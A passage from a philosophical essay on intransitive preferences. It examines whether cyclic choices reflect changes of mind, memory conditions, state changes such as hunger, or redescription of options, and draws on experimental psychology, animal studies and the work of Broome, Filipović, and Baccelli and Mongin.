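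The charge of vacuity still holds after this correction, since it requires only that some transitive ranking fit the third choice. But the correction makes the change-of-mind reading more plausible, because Cyril need not have reversed his whole ranking. He may have come to like F less, or H more, without changing his opinion of how the other two compare. An interpreter who wants to attribute as little change as possible should prefer either of these to a complete reversal.

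### Assuming that tastes stay constant

The psychologist Ward Edwards had considered the objection in 1954 and dismissed it as a "quibble". In a passage that Piper quotes, he argues that experimenters must assume that tastes stay constant during an experiment, because otherwise no experiment on choice could be meaningful and the whole theory of choice would become empty.

Experimenters may need some such assumption, as Edwards says, but that does not make it true. A cycle is evidence against the combination of transitivity and constant tastes, but his rule counts it only against transitivity. Piper, by contrast, thinks that the theory of choice may survive if it claims to explain less, and that if it cannot, we should give up the theory rather than the quibble. Edwards also assumes more constancy than an experiment requires. Even if tastes could change, but at most once in an hour, many possible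 records would still be incompatible with transitive preferences.

Davidson and his co-authors had a less sweeping reply. Because they saw preferences as lasting dispositions, they took Mr S.'s choices as evidence that his ranking was irrational, but they would reconsider if they learned that he had changed his mind about the full and assistant professorships after his first two choices.

Piper answers that changing one's mind after every selection is the same as having a series of momentary rankings, so talk of dispositions does not help. If the three choices are the only evidence, she is right that they fit both descriptions. But if preferences are dispositions, a cycle is evidence against transitivity until somebody finds a reason to think that the chooser changed, whereas it is no evidence against transitivity if preferences are momentary.

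This reply requires a minimum duration for a disposition, which the 1955 paper does not give. If a disposition can be as short as the gap between two trials, it is no different from a momentary ranking. A reasonable minimum probably depends on what the preference is about. An appetite for something salty might last ten minutes, but a ranking of careers that lasted only that long would hardly count as a preference. The reply also requires a way to detect changes of mind. The obvious way is to ask the chooser, but Davidson and his co-authors leave open whether introspection should count as evidence.

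Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, conceded that without repeated choices one can always attribute a cycle to a change in taste. He imagined a car buyer who starts with the simplest model, at $2,089. The buyer adds power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, then a good radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, each time because the extra cost seems small. With all the accessories, the car costs $2,593, and the buyer may now prefer the simplest model because the accessories together are not worth the extra $504 to him. His preferences may be intransitive, or the value he places on the accessories may have changed while he was choosing. Tversky warned that anyone who misapplies the second explanation will overlook genuine intransitivity.

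If the buyer came back five times and made the same choices each time, time-indexing would still fit every choice, but his liking for accessories would have to recover before each visit and collapse at the end of it. The explanation becomes stranger still if a salesman presents the pairs in random order and the same cycle keeps appearing. The occasions on which the buyer chooses between G and H then have nothing in common except the pair on offer. Because that pair predicts his choice and the date does not, the theory that his preferences depend on the date is much less appealing.

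### Remembering earlier comparisons

To keep transitivity, Piper adds two psychological conditions that the standard notation leaves out. The chooser must have the concept of one thing ranking above another and must remember the earlier comparisons. Piper gives the example of a woman, Winifred, who selects F over G and then G over H. When Winifred compares F with H, she remembers both results, concludes that F ranks above H, and selects F.

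Rex has the concept of ranking, but by t3 he has forgotten his first two comparisons, and he selects H over F. Piper then applies transitivity to all three of his choices. The second and third give G over F, the third and first give H over G, and the first and second give F over H. Every option then ranks above every other, and H both is and is not preferred to F. Piper concludes that Rex has not ranked the options at all. Wallace remembers every comparison, but he has not ranked the options either, because he has no concept of ranking to apply to them.

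These cases rest on the idea that a genuine preference is a rule that holds independently of time, while a selection is an event at a particular time. According to Piper, anyone who ranks F over G and G over H thereby ranks F over H, and is committed to that ranking in the third choice. Choosing H over F completes a cycle and breaks the rule. In the second volume of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, she restates the consequence that if transitivity is close to a conceptual truth about preferring, someone who violates it has no genuine preferences among the three options.

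Piper also uses the idea to argue against explaining every cycle as a change of mind. She describes a man called Amos, who ranks honesty, being entertaining and tact in a circle. If Amos has merely changed his mind, then he can take up and drop his basic values from one moment to the next. Clyde, a more extreme case, reorders all his priorities every time he chooses. This keeps his preferences transitive at each moment, but Piper thinks he loses his psychological consistency and becomes little more than a physical object that persists from one choice to the next.

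Neither case counts much against a single change of mind about restaurants. Amos's case is troubling because people don't usually revise their values in minutes, and Clyde's because his changes have no limit. But Clyde may not be irrational. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that the core requirements of decision theory can be justified instrumentally only to agents who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. If that is right, and Clyde doesn't want that stability, decision theory gives him no reason to stop changing his mind.

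Memory seems to be the wrong condition, or at least not enough. A man with severe amnesia who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water will take coffee over water without remembering anything, because his tastes have not changed. Winifred could remember both earlier comparisons perfectly and still find at t3 that F no longer appeals to her. If she then selected H, we could not tell from her memory whether she had changed her mind or had intransitive preferences. Piper in effect grants this when she says that Wallace could learn to rank things provided he does not thoroughly change his mind about his earlier orderings.

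The conditions are also hard to reconcile with experimental practice. Tversky wanted each repetition to be independent of the last, so he mixed irrelevant gambles into his sessions to make earlier choices harder to remember. By Piper's standard, this pushed his participants towards Rex's position, and any cycles would show that they had not ranked the gambles. Reminding participants of their earlier choices would meet her conditions better, but a transitive record might then reflect a wish to look consistent. Tversky cites evidence that people who see their own intransitivities tend to change their choices to remove them.

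Piper's remedy also rules out intransitive preference. Under unlimited charity, someone who chooses in a circle has a series of transitive rankings, whereas on Piper's account the same person has no genuine preference. Piper's position is close to Davidson's view that coherence is a condition of having preferences. Unlike unlimited charity, it lets a cycle count as evidence that the person lacks a genuine preference, but a cycle still can't show that a preference is intransitive.

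### Limiting the number of changes

Choice theorists have found a way to give the change-of-mind reading some content without any psychology, by counting the rankings needed to explain a person's choices. They usually start from a choice function, which records what the person chooses from each menu but not when. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) look for the smallest collection of rankings such that every choice is the best in its menu according to at least one of them. Some collection always works, since each menu could have its own ranking. If one ranking is enough, the chooser is rational in the usual sense. The more rankings an explanation needs, the less meaningful it is.

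With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain a chooser's choices. Suppose the chooser does not take option b from the full menu. Each other option a gets a ranking with a first and b second. When the chooser takes a, the ranking headed by a explains the choice. When the chooser takes b, the menu must lack some option x, and the ranking headed by x puts b above everything else on the menu. Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, and nine rankings can explain any pattern of choices from them. As the number of options grows, the proportion of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero. With three options the maximum is two, and the cycle F over G, G over H, H over F needs two.

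This measure lets the chooser switch freely between rankings. Ferreira and Gravel (2017), in *Choice with Time*, restrict the switching by recording the period in which each menu is offered, so that the chooser can choose differently from the same menu at different times. Their chooser follows one ranking up to some date unknown to the observer, and possibly another from then on.

This model can be tested by going through the choices in order and cutting the record just before the first choice that is inconsistent with a single ranking of everything so far. The record fits at most one change of preference if and only if the choices from the cut onward also fit a single ranking. Suppose two diners each choose between meat and a vegetarian dish on three occasions. The one who chooses meat, vegetarian, meat must have changed preferences twice, while the one who chooses meat, meat, vegetarian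 may have become a vegetarian after the second meal. Without the dates, the two records would be indistinguishable.

Ferreira and Gravel note that the test extends easily to any fixed number of changes. If the chooser may adopt a new ranking in every period, however, every record passes, and this seems to be the vacuity that Piper complains of. Transitivity can still be tested when preferences are dated, provided the number of changes is limited and the record is long enough that it could require more changes than the limit allows.

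The running example passes the test for one change, with the cut just before t3. If the chooser repeats the same three choices in the same order, H over F at t3 and F over G at t4 both fit the ranking H, F, G. But G over H at t5 contradicts that ranking, so a single change can't explain all five choices. After five rounds, or fifteen choices, the chooser must have changed rankings at least seven times, because any three choices in a row form a cycle and no ranking fits more than two of them. Kalai and colleagues' measure would still be two.

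The number of changes of mind needed to explain the choices depends heavily on the order of the pairs. If the chooser compares F with G five times, then G with H five times, and then H with F five times, the same fifteen choices need only one change. No one can prove mathematically how many changes are too many. Seven changes in half an hour would be absurd for a dietary principle, but perhaps not for a choice between two songs.

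Ferreira and Gravel also use the dates to describe other ways past choices might matter. In one model, the chooser either takes the best option or sticks with whatever they took last time. This inertia cannot explain a cycle of three choices, because each option wins exactly once, so no choice repeats the one before.

In another model, the chooser has one fixed ranking but has to discover it by trial and error, so their choices need to be consistent only between options they have already tried. The running example fits this model because F, G and H each win once, so every choice could be a first try by someone whose ranking never changed. If the chooser then made the same three choices again, the model could not explain them, since by then the chooser would have tried all three options. The model suits restaurants, where choosing one normally means eating there. It is less suitable for hypothetical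 job candidates, because someone who picks a file in an experiment never finds out what the candidate is like to work with.

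## Checking whether preferences changed between choices

A change of mind can explain any cycle after the fact, as Piper objected, but it should also affect later choices. Someone who came to like F less just before t3 should still like it less a few minutes later. A researcher can check this by asking more questions, assuming that preferences usually last longer than the gap between two trials. Davidson (2001) gives this assumption some support in *Essays on Actions and Events*, noting that people have general knowledge of how long various preferences tend to last and what makes them change or fade.

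### Asking the same questions again

Suppose that, after the three choices of the running example, the researcher repeats the questions in a new order, with G against H at t4, H against F at t5 and F against G at t6. If the chooser changed their mind once and the new ranking lasts, at least one of the first two answers must reverse, because no ranking with H above F fits both. The other explanations predict different answers:

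| Explanation | F–G and G–H asked again | H–F asked again | Further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting change | at least one answer reverses | H again | the new ranking repeats |
| Brief change at t3 only | both answers the same | F | the old ranking repeats |
| Stable cycle | both answers the same | H again | the cycle repeats in any order |
| Fixed ranking with random slips | either may reverse | may reverse | reversals come and go, whatever the order |

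Asking all three questions again can reveal a brief change in preference. Someone who briefly preferred H at t3, then went back to the ranking F, G, H, would repeat their answers to the first two questions. A researcher who repeated only those two questions would mistake this person for someone with a stable cycle.

Random slips can imitate a stable cycle too. Suppose that the chooser has a fixed ranking, that all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, and that each choice agrees with the ranking four times in five. After one cycle, the chooser will repeat the first two answers about 28% of the time and all three about 11% of the time. The chance of giving the same three answers in two further rounds is little more than 1%. (The psychologist Michael Birnbaum's error models estimate the rate of slips from repetitions of this kind.)

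The new order matters most when the retest is in a separate session. If the chooser tires of F towards the end of every session, a second session in the original order will produce the same cycle. In the new order, the choice between F and G comes last, so the chooser picks G, reversing the earlier answer.

### Davidson and Carlsmith's experiment

A retest is informative only if asking a question doesn't affect later answers. Davidson tested Frank Ramsey's theory of choice under uncertainty, which predicts later choices only if beliefs and values stay the same. A subject who has just watched a coin land, or won some money, may see the next gamble differently. Davidson and his colleagues tried to eliminate such influences, but he began to wonder whether merely answering the questions affected later choices.

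In the experiment Davidson ran with Merrill Carlsmith, subjects chose between the alternatives in every possible pair from a small set, and repeated this over a series of sessions. The alternatives were complex enough that subjects could not remember their earlier choices. Davidson and Carlsmith deferred all payoffs to the end so that subjects could not learn from wins and losses. They searched each person's choices within each session for cycles.

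People became steadily more consistent, and after six sessions every subject's choices contained almost no cycles. Unexpectedly, almost no cycles remained either when Davidson combined a person's choices from all the sessions and took the majority for each pair. He does not report how many people took part or how many alternatives they compared, so it is hard to tell how far either result generalises.

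The subjects' later choices differed from their earlier ones, even though they received no reward or feedback between sessions. On one reading, something about making the choices must have changed their preferences. On the other, their preferences were there from the start and their choices came to express them better, so the early cycles were slips, or what Davidson calls failures of perception or execution. He thought that people tend to favour the second reading once they hear that the inconsistencies fade without any learning, and he took this as a sign of how readily we interpret choices as consistent.

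Davidson found it impossible to construct a formal theory that explained the results. He does not say why, but two possible theories each leave something unexplained. A fixed ranking with slips that become rarer would fit both findings. If each choice agrees with the ranking 80% of the time at first and 98% later, the chance that a given three options form a cycle falls from 16% to about 2%. But this theory does not explain why slips become rarer, because the experiment had removed the rewards, feedback and memories that normally explain why people get better at a task. A theory in which each choice changes the ranking can explain why consistency grows, but not why early choices already lean towards the ranking that people end up with.

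It is not certain that preferences changed between choices. Majority choices pooled over all the sessions can look consistent simply because the later sessions were. For example, if somebody answered a question one way in the first two of six sessions and the other way in the last four, the majority follows the last four. A better check would be to compare the choices from the first two sessions alone with the final ranking. If they mostly agree, that supports the view that people had these preferences from the start. If the early choices don't predict the final ranking, people probably formed their preferences along the way.

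### Whether choosing alters preference

Another way to separate the two readings is to study how a single choice affects later judgements. Psychologists have done this since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice paradigm. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rate or rank the whole set again. The chosen item usually moves up and the rejected one usually moves down. The standard explanation, cognitive dissonance, is that people feel uncomfortable about giving up something attractive, so they come to like it less.

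Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, object that the same pattern can arise when nobody's preferences change, because a choice is evidence of what the chooser already liked. Suppose Jane and John each rank fifteen posters, and both put P seventh and Q ninth. Jane then chooses P and John chooses Q. John's choice suggests that his first ranking may have placed P too high or Q too low, so his second ranking is likely to correct this. The researcher will then record that Q rose after John chose it, even if his tastes never changed. Comparing choosers with people who make no choice does not solve the problem, because researchers usually exclude participants like John who chose the lower-ranked item, as about a quarter of choosers do on average.

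One of Chen and Risen's examples is close to the running example. In a 2007 study by Louisa Egan and colleagues, four-year-olds who had rated three stickers equally chose between two of them, and then between the rejected sticker and the third. They took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, against 53% for children who had made no first choice. Chen and Risen expect a child with a fixed ranking to take the rejected sticker about a third of the time, not the 50% that the researchers had expected if choosing had no effect. A child who takes F over G probably has one of the rankings F-G-H, F-H-G or H-F-G, and two of these three put H above G. Slips raise the expected share slightly, to 37% if the six possible rankings are equally common and each choice agrees with the child's ranking 94% of the time.

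Chen and Risen then measured how much apparent change occurs before any choice. Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice before the second ranking and half after it. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, even though the second group had not yet chosen when they ranked the prints again and did not know they would be asked to. The difference between the groups was not significant.

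In that experiment, students made twelve choices and received only one of the prints they picked, so they may have had little to rationalise. In a second experiment, a hundred students were promised the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when the choice came first and 0.94 when it came last, a difference just short of conventional significance (p = 0.06). Choosing may have had some effect, but about half of the apparent change occurred without it.

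The students who ranked twice before choosing also let us test whether preferences drifted or the rankings were merely noisy. If preferences drift and each ranking measures them perfectly, only the latest ranking should help predict the next choice. If preferences are fixed and the rankings are noisy, the earlier ranking should help too. Chen and Risen conclude from the first experiment that it did, but their figures do not seem to support this. When the second ranking kept the original order of the two prints, 28 of 31 students chose in line with it. When it reversed the order, 8 of 9 did. The earlier ranking therefore added almost nothing, though nine students are too few to be sure. The same test would work on repeated pairwise choices.

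Chen and Risen also offered a proof that fixed preferences always produce apparent change in this direction if rankings and choices reflect preferences imperfectly. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the theorem is false. The proof assumes that two items rated two points apart the first time will, on average, be rated two points apart the second time. But a wide gap in the first rating is often partly due to chance, in which case it tends to narrow in the second.

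In their counterexample, one option has a true rating of 1, 2 or 3 and the other a true rating of 2, 3 or 4, and each reported rating may be a point too high or too low. Suppose somebody reports 0 for the first option and 2 for the second. The 0 must come from a true rating of 1, and the 2 from a true rating of 2 or 3. If a fifth of reports are a point too high and a fifth are a point too low, the true gap is 1.25 points on average, while the reported gap is 2. If this person chooses the second option, which they really prefer, and then rates both again, the reported gap will shrink by 0.75 points on average. They will seem to like the chosen option less relative to the other, even though their preferences haven't changed.

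Much of the criticism still holds after the correction. Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that, under a few mild assumptions, fixed preferences do produce apparent change in the usual direction when the first ratings are equal. The argument about the children's stickers does not depend on the theorem. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the paradigm is flawed, but they think that decades of positive results remain informative, since an artefact alone should sometimes have produced negative ones. This seems a little generous, because, as they point out, dissonance studies typically use items with similar ratings, and in their own simulations the artefact was positive when the ratings were close.

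Better evidence comes from experiments that break the link between existing tastes and the choice. Alós-Ferrer and Shi describe a 2010 study of blind choice by Tali Sharot and colleagues, in which participants believed they had made choices that the experimenter had fixed in advance. Their ratings still shifted in favour of what they thought they had chosen. Alós-Ferrer and other colleagues found a similar effect in 2012 with real choices. They paired one randomly selected item with something the participant liked less, so that it would almost certainly be chosen, and another with something the participant liked more, so that it would be rejected.

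Choosing probably does change preferences somewhat, then, but in a way that makes cycles less likely. By t3 in the running example, F has won its only comparison and H has lost its only one. If winning makes an option more attractive and losing makes it less so, the chooser should be more inclined to take F over H, which gives a transitive record. The order of the pairs doesn't matter, because to complete any cycle of three, the chooser must take an option that lost its earlier comparison over one that won. So this effect cannot explain why someone's first three choices form a cycle. It might explain why cycles became less common in Davidson and Carlsmith's experiment, but only if the subjects' changed preferences outlasted their memory of the choices.

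### Hunger and other changes of state

Preferences can also change for reasons unrelated to earlier choices. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, imagine a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences are not irrational, because the diner's state has changed between the choices. A similar change can go unnoticed in animal experiments. Animals have to learn about the options by trying them, and the food they get while learning can affect what they choose later.

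Their experiments on starlings tested this explanation on a different kind of inconsistency. Several studies had found that adding an inferior option, or decoy, changes how animals choose between two others. The starlings pecked at coloured keys for food. One key gave five units after ten seconds and another gave two units after four seconds, so both gave half a unit per second of waiting. The decoy was a third key that gave either five units after twenty seconds or one unit after four, which is a quarter of a unit per second in both cases. But because a minute always passed between trials, birds with the five-unit decoy took in considerably more food over a session than birds with the one-unit decoy.

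Schuck-Paim and colleagues first left out the decoys and gave ten birds free food to match what each decoy would have supplied. The birds favoured the larger, slower reward more strongly when they got less free food. Twelve other birds, in two groups of six, then faced the decoys. In one group, food intake varied with the decoy, and the preference for the larger reward again tended to be stronger with the decoy that supplied less food (p = 0.06). In the other group, the researchers topped up the food until intake was equal and found no effect of the decoy on this preference.

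With only six birds, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. The experiment without decoys is more persuasive, because it shows that food intake alone can shift the birds' choices. The apparent violations of rationality also occurred only when Schuck-Paim and colleagues compared choices made at different intakes. They found none when they compared choices with and without the decoy at the same intake.

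They suggest that hunger may explain an earlier result with grey jays. Before the main test, one group of jays chose repeatedly between one raisin and three, and another group chose between two options of one raisin each. The second group was later more willing to go deep into a tube, where the risk presumably seemed greater, to get three raisins. The original study explained this as a cognitive bias. But the first group had already collected about 62 raisins per bird and the second only 25, so the second group may have needed the food more.

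None of this shows that hunger produces cycles. The starling experiments did not test for them. They found a change in how strongly the birds favoured one reward, but a cycle in the birds' usual choices would require some preference to reverse. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (Yamada, 2017) tested for cycles in six marmosets, which chose between five foods, two at a time, under three feeding schedules. Cycles formed in 15.8% of the possible triples of choices when the animals were sated and 5.4% when they were hungry. Random choices would have given 25%.

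Hunger does not seem to have changed how the animals ranked the foods. Yamada found no significant change in any animal's preferences between the schedules, and hungry animals chose their favourites more reliably. The simplest explanation is that hungry animals made fewer mistakes. But with only twenty choices per animal on each schedule, the study could easily have missed a modest change in ranking. Each animal also faced only one pair of foods a day, so every cycle combined choices from three days. Day-to-day changes in taste could have caused some of the cycles, but tastes would have had to vary more in sated animals than in hungry ones.

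Hunger is easier to test than an unexplained change of mind because a researcher can measure or control it without looking at the choices. The researcher could ask the diner all three questions before dinner and all three again afterwards. If both sets of answers are transitive, the original cycle came from combining choices made with different appetites. If the diner already chooses in a cycle before dinner, with no change in appetite between the questions, the meal cannot explain the cycle.

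## Reading a cycle as a difference between options

The diner whose choices among lamb, ice cream and coffee formed a cycle during a meal may have had the same preferences throughout. Lamb on an empty stomach and lamb on a full one may be two different options, and the diner may have liked the first best and the second least all along. This relabelling, which philosophers usually call redescription or reindividuation, keeps the ranking fixed but increases the number of options. It can remove any cycle, so most of the debate is about when it is legitimate.

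### Dating the options

One objection to transitivity is that someone might prefer x to y and y to z at one time and, with good reason, z to x at another. In 1955, Davidson and colleagues replied that x at the first time is a different alternative from x at the second. If we call these x1 and x2 and keep y and z unchanged, the cycle becomes x1 ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x2. The same relabelling turns the running example into F1 ≻ G ≻ H ≻ F3, an ordinary ranking of four options.

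If we date the relation instead, we are saying that the chooser has come to like F less, whereas dating the options means that F itself has got worse, perhaps because the restaurant lost its chef. In that second case, the chooser could have said at t1 that F without its chef belonged at the bottom. People can often state a fixed ranking of dated options in advance, such as coffee in the morning, then tea, then coffee at bedtime, but they rarely announce a change of mind before it happens. Whether the chooser could have given the ranking in advance may therefore help distinguish the two cases. The 1955 reply treats a change in the chooser's valuations as a change in the alternatives.

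Because only F is split in two, the chain still implies that the chooser would have taken F over H at t1 and would take G over F at t3. A researcher can check both by asking at the right time. The chain also implies that F1 is better than F3, which is harder to check because nobody can choose between last week's dinner and tonight's. If the researcher dates G and H as well, these implications disappear.

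### Labelling each option by its rival

Labeling options by date is a clumsy way to handle a recurring cycle, because each round of choices needs a new set of options. If the label instead names the option's rival, it can stay the same from round to round.

Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024) illustrates the method with an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but he likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault. He therefore prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If Fiat-rather-than-Renault and Fiat-rather-than-Volkswagen count as different options, he can rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, which removes the cycle. The same method works on any cycle of three options.

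We can go further and label every option in the running example. Writing F|G for "F when the alternative is G", the three choices become:

- F|G ≻ G|F
- G|H ≻ H|G
- H|F ≻ F|H

There are now six options, and no two comparisons share an option. The chooser therefore satisfies transitivity, but no set of answers could have violated it. Of the 720 possible rankings of the six options, 90 fit these choices, and 90 fit each of the other seven patterns that three pairwise choices can produce, including the six that originally looked transitive.

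Even if each option is labelled by its alternative, so that F|G means F when the other option is G, someone who takes F over G on Monday and G over F on Tuesday has still reversed a preference. But a utility for F|G, like a number assigned to a pair, cannot be used to predict whether someone would choose F over a new alternative.

Such labels would be no more useful for measuring length. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, quotes Davidson as saying that we must strive to interpret "longer than" and "preferred to" so that they are transitive. If we label each rod by the rod lying next to it, even Davidson's three rods that stick out past one another in a circle satisfy transitivity without any effort, but we still cannot say how long any of them is.

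### When the menu changes what an option is

Some relabelling is clearly reasonable. A dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl may happily take one when two remain, because taking the last one leaves nothing for anybody else. The economist Amartya Sen used examples of this kind in 1993 to argue that purely formal conditions on choice do not exhaust what we mean by rationality. Two more of them appear in Baccelli and Mongin (2021), *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*

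In the first example, a guest chooses from slices of cake. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice, she takes the medium one. Offered only the small and the medium, she takes the small one. Her choices violate Sen's property α, which requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any smaller part of that menu that contains it. No ranking of the slices fits her choices, but she seems to be following a sensible rule of taking the second-largest slice.

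Her pairwise choices contain no cycle, though. With two slices, the second-largest is always the smaller one, so she takes small over medium, medium over large and small over large, and these choices are transitive. The conflict appears only when all three slices are offered. Sen's case therefore supports relabelling in general, but it isn't an example of a cycle that relabelling removes.

Baccelli and Mongin consider two ways to relabel the slices. One describes each option by what everybody gets, for example "small for her and medium for the other guest". The two menus then have no option in common, so property α holds vacuously. The other describes each slice by its rank. They say that property α holds only vacuously here too, but that seems wrong. If the labels are "largest", "second-largest" and "third-largest", the menu of two lies inside the menu of three. Since the guest takes the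 second-largest slice from three, property α requires her to take the second-largest from two, and she does. With these labels, we can also predict what she will do with four slices. This is possible because the labels merge options as well as splitting them. The medium slice among three and the small slice among two, for example, count as the same option.

In the other example, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns something about her host from the longer menu. Baccelli and Mongin report that the economist Walter Bossert treats "going for tea" as covering two possible outcomes, tea in a house where people take cocaine and tea in a house where they don't. Both are possible under the first invitation, but the offer of cocaine rules out the second outcome. A single ranking then fits both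 decisions, provided that she would rather risk the tea than stay at home.

This explanation is easy to check without changing the menu. If a neighbour tells her about the cocaine, she should turn down an invitation that mentions only tea. The guest who avoids the largest slice out of politeness should probably take it when she is eating alone. Herb's labels can't be checked this way because they refer only to the list of shares in front of him.

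### Broome's limit

The philosopher John Broome gives an example of a pairwise cycle. As Filipović retells it, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home instead would be cowardly, whereas visiting Rome instead would count as cultured. If staying at home with cowardice and staying at home without it are different options, Maurice's ranking is transitive. From best to worst, it is: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

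Broome uses Maurice against what he calls the moderate Humean. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational by itself. An extreme Humean stops there, while a moderate one adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including intransitive ones. The case against the moderate position has five steps:

1. Maurice avoids the charge of intransitivity by distinguishing two ways of staying at home.
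2. If people may distinguish options however they like, anybody can avoid the charge in the same way, and transitivity forbids nothing.
3. So transitivity needs a limit on relabelling. Broome's limit is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier.
4. Where there is no justifier, rationality requires indifference, so a preference between the two outcomes would be irrational by itself.
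5. The moderate Humean denies that any preference is irrational by itself, and so cannot accept the limit that would give transitivity some content.

Broome holds that a justifier must affect how good the outcome is. If staying at home really would be cowardly, that makes staying worse and gives Maurice a justifier. Herb presumably has none, because a Fiat share pays the same whichever other share was on the list. Fiat then counts as one option, and Herb's preferences are intransitive.

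Filipović objects that the line is hard to draw. Suppose Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly after turning down the real thing. If that feeling makes staying at home worse, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't make his Fiat shares worse. If it doesn't, Maurice may wonder why he should follow a rule that requires him to ignore something he minds. What counts as cowardly also depends on where a person lives, so two people could make the same choices for the same reasons and only one of them would be rational.

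This is a serious problem for a researcher who hoped to test transitivity by looking at choices. On Broome's view, nobody can say whether Maurice's three choices form a cycle without first deciding whether cowardice makes a day at home worse, and the choices can't show whether it does. The problem doesn't refute Broome, who wants to show that rationality requires more than formal consistency.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects any substantial limit in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*. Suppose that reason requires indifference between x and y, but someone wants x more and would pay to get it. If the theory cannot distinguish x from y, it implies that she acts against her own desires when she pays. Schwarz thinks she acts in line with her desires, and that the desire itself is irrational. This is a good objection to merging x and y, but a weaker one to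 step 4, which keeps them separate and criticises the preference. Broome treats the two versions as equivalent, but the second describes this person better.

Others have tried to do without Broome's values. Mamou argues in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) that decision theory assumes the description captures everything relevant to the agent, so it cannot determine whether the description is legitimate. Filipović replies that this excuses Herb, because Herb cares a great deal about which shares appear together. He would rather keep the coarse options and stop requiring transitivity in every domain. On that view, Maurice's preferences really are intransitive, and there is nothing wrong with them.

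### Comparisons that nobody can offer

If Maurice's new ranking is transitive, he must prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. But he can never choose between these two, because whenever mountaineering is on offer, staying at home is cowardly. Menu labels make the problem much worse. The six labelled options in the running example form fifteen pairs, and a researcher can offer only three of them. For instance, nobody can choose between F|G and H|F, because a person who picks F when the alternative is H gets F|H, not F|G.

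The philosopher James Dreier, whose proposal Filipović discusses, thinks that people still have preferences about such pairs. Maurice can imagine staying at home somehow without the cowardice, and ask himself whether he would prefer that to the mountains. If he wouldn't, his preferences are intransitive even after the relabelling. Transitivity then rules out some preferences again, without anyone having to decide what Maurice ought to care about.

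Filipović grants that people can answer these questions, but points out that Herb could answer them too. Herb may well say that Fiat-rather-than-Renault beats Volkswagen, and his actual choices would still look just as circular. This shows that people who seem irrational can satisfy Dreier's condition, though it could still exclude someone whose hypothetical answers are inconsistent. A larger problem is that the evidence now comes from what people say about imaginary cases, and anyone who holds that a preference is just a pattern of choice cannot use such evidence.

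A researcher could get closer to a real test with Maurice. Suppose he has agreed to go mountaineering and a storm closes the mountain, so he stays at home without having refused anything. If he is relieved, he probably does prefer home without cowardice to the mountains. If he is disappointed, cowardice was not why he ranked staying at home last. It is hard to think of a similar arrangement for Herb. The researcher could let him choose which list of shares to see, but that choice would indirectly offer him the shares on both lists.

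Dreier also warns against assuming that people have an unusual extra preference just because it would make sense of their choices. Baccelli and Mongin agree, and think the best available rule is to distinguish outcomes only where the agent actually prefers one to the other. They add that asking the agent may not be enough to establish this. A guest can recognise which slice would be the polite choice and still not care about being polite.

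### Redescribing risks and uncertainties

Baccelli and Mongin think a rule about labels is not enough. They object that redescriptions tend to save an axiom only trivially, often cover some outcomes but not others, and take no account of the theories that decision theorists have already built for the same cases. They therefore develop each redescription into a proper theory and check whether it still works. Only one of their three cases concerns ordering. The other two, Allais's and Ellsberg's paradoxes, are about how people treat risk and uncertainty, and someone with transitive preferences can make the choices described in either.

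| Case | Condition under threat | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sen's cake and tea | Property α, which any choices based on a ranking must satisfy | Saved, but only vacuously |
| Allais's paradox | The sure-thing principle of expected utility theory | Fails |
| Ellsberg's paradox | The sure-thing principle, and the assumption that people assign probabilities | Comes close |

To develop the cake case, they use a theory by Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura in which a norm forbids certain options on each menu, here the largest slice. They restate property α so that it applies only to permitted options. The medium slice is forbidden when it is the larger of two, so the restated condition does not apply to the guest's two choices, and they count it as trivially satisfied. Other choices could still violate it. If the guest took the second-largest slice from a menu of four, the condition would require her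 to take the same slice after the smallest was removed. By contrast, if options are labelled by menu, no set of pairwise choices can violate transitivity.

Allais's paradox starts with a choice between 100 million francs for certain and a lottery that offers a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people would take the certain money. The same people may then choose a 10% chance of 500 million over an 11% chance of 100 million. This combination violates expected utility theory, because the second pair is the first with an 89% chance of 100 million removed from both options. The usual redescription treats winning nothing in the first choice as a different outcome from winning nothing in the second, because the first would come with regret.

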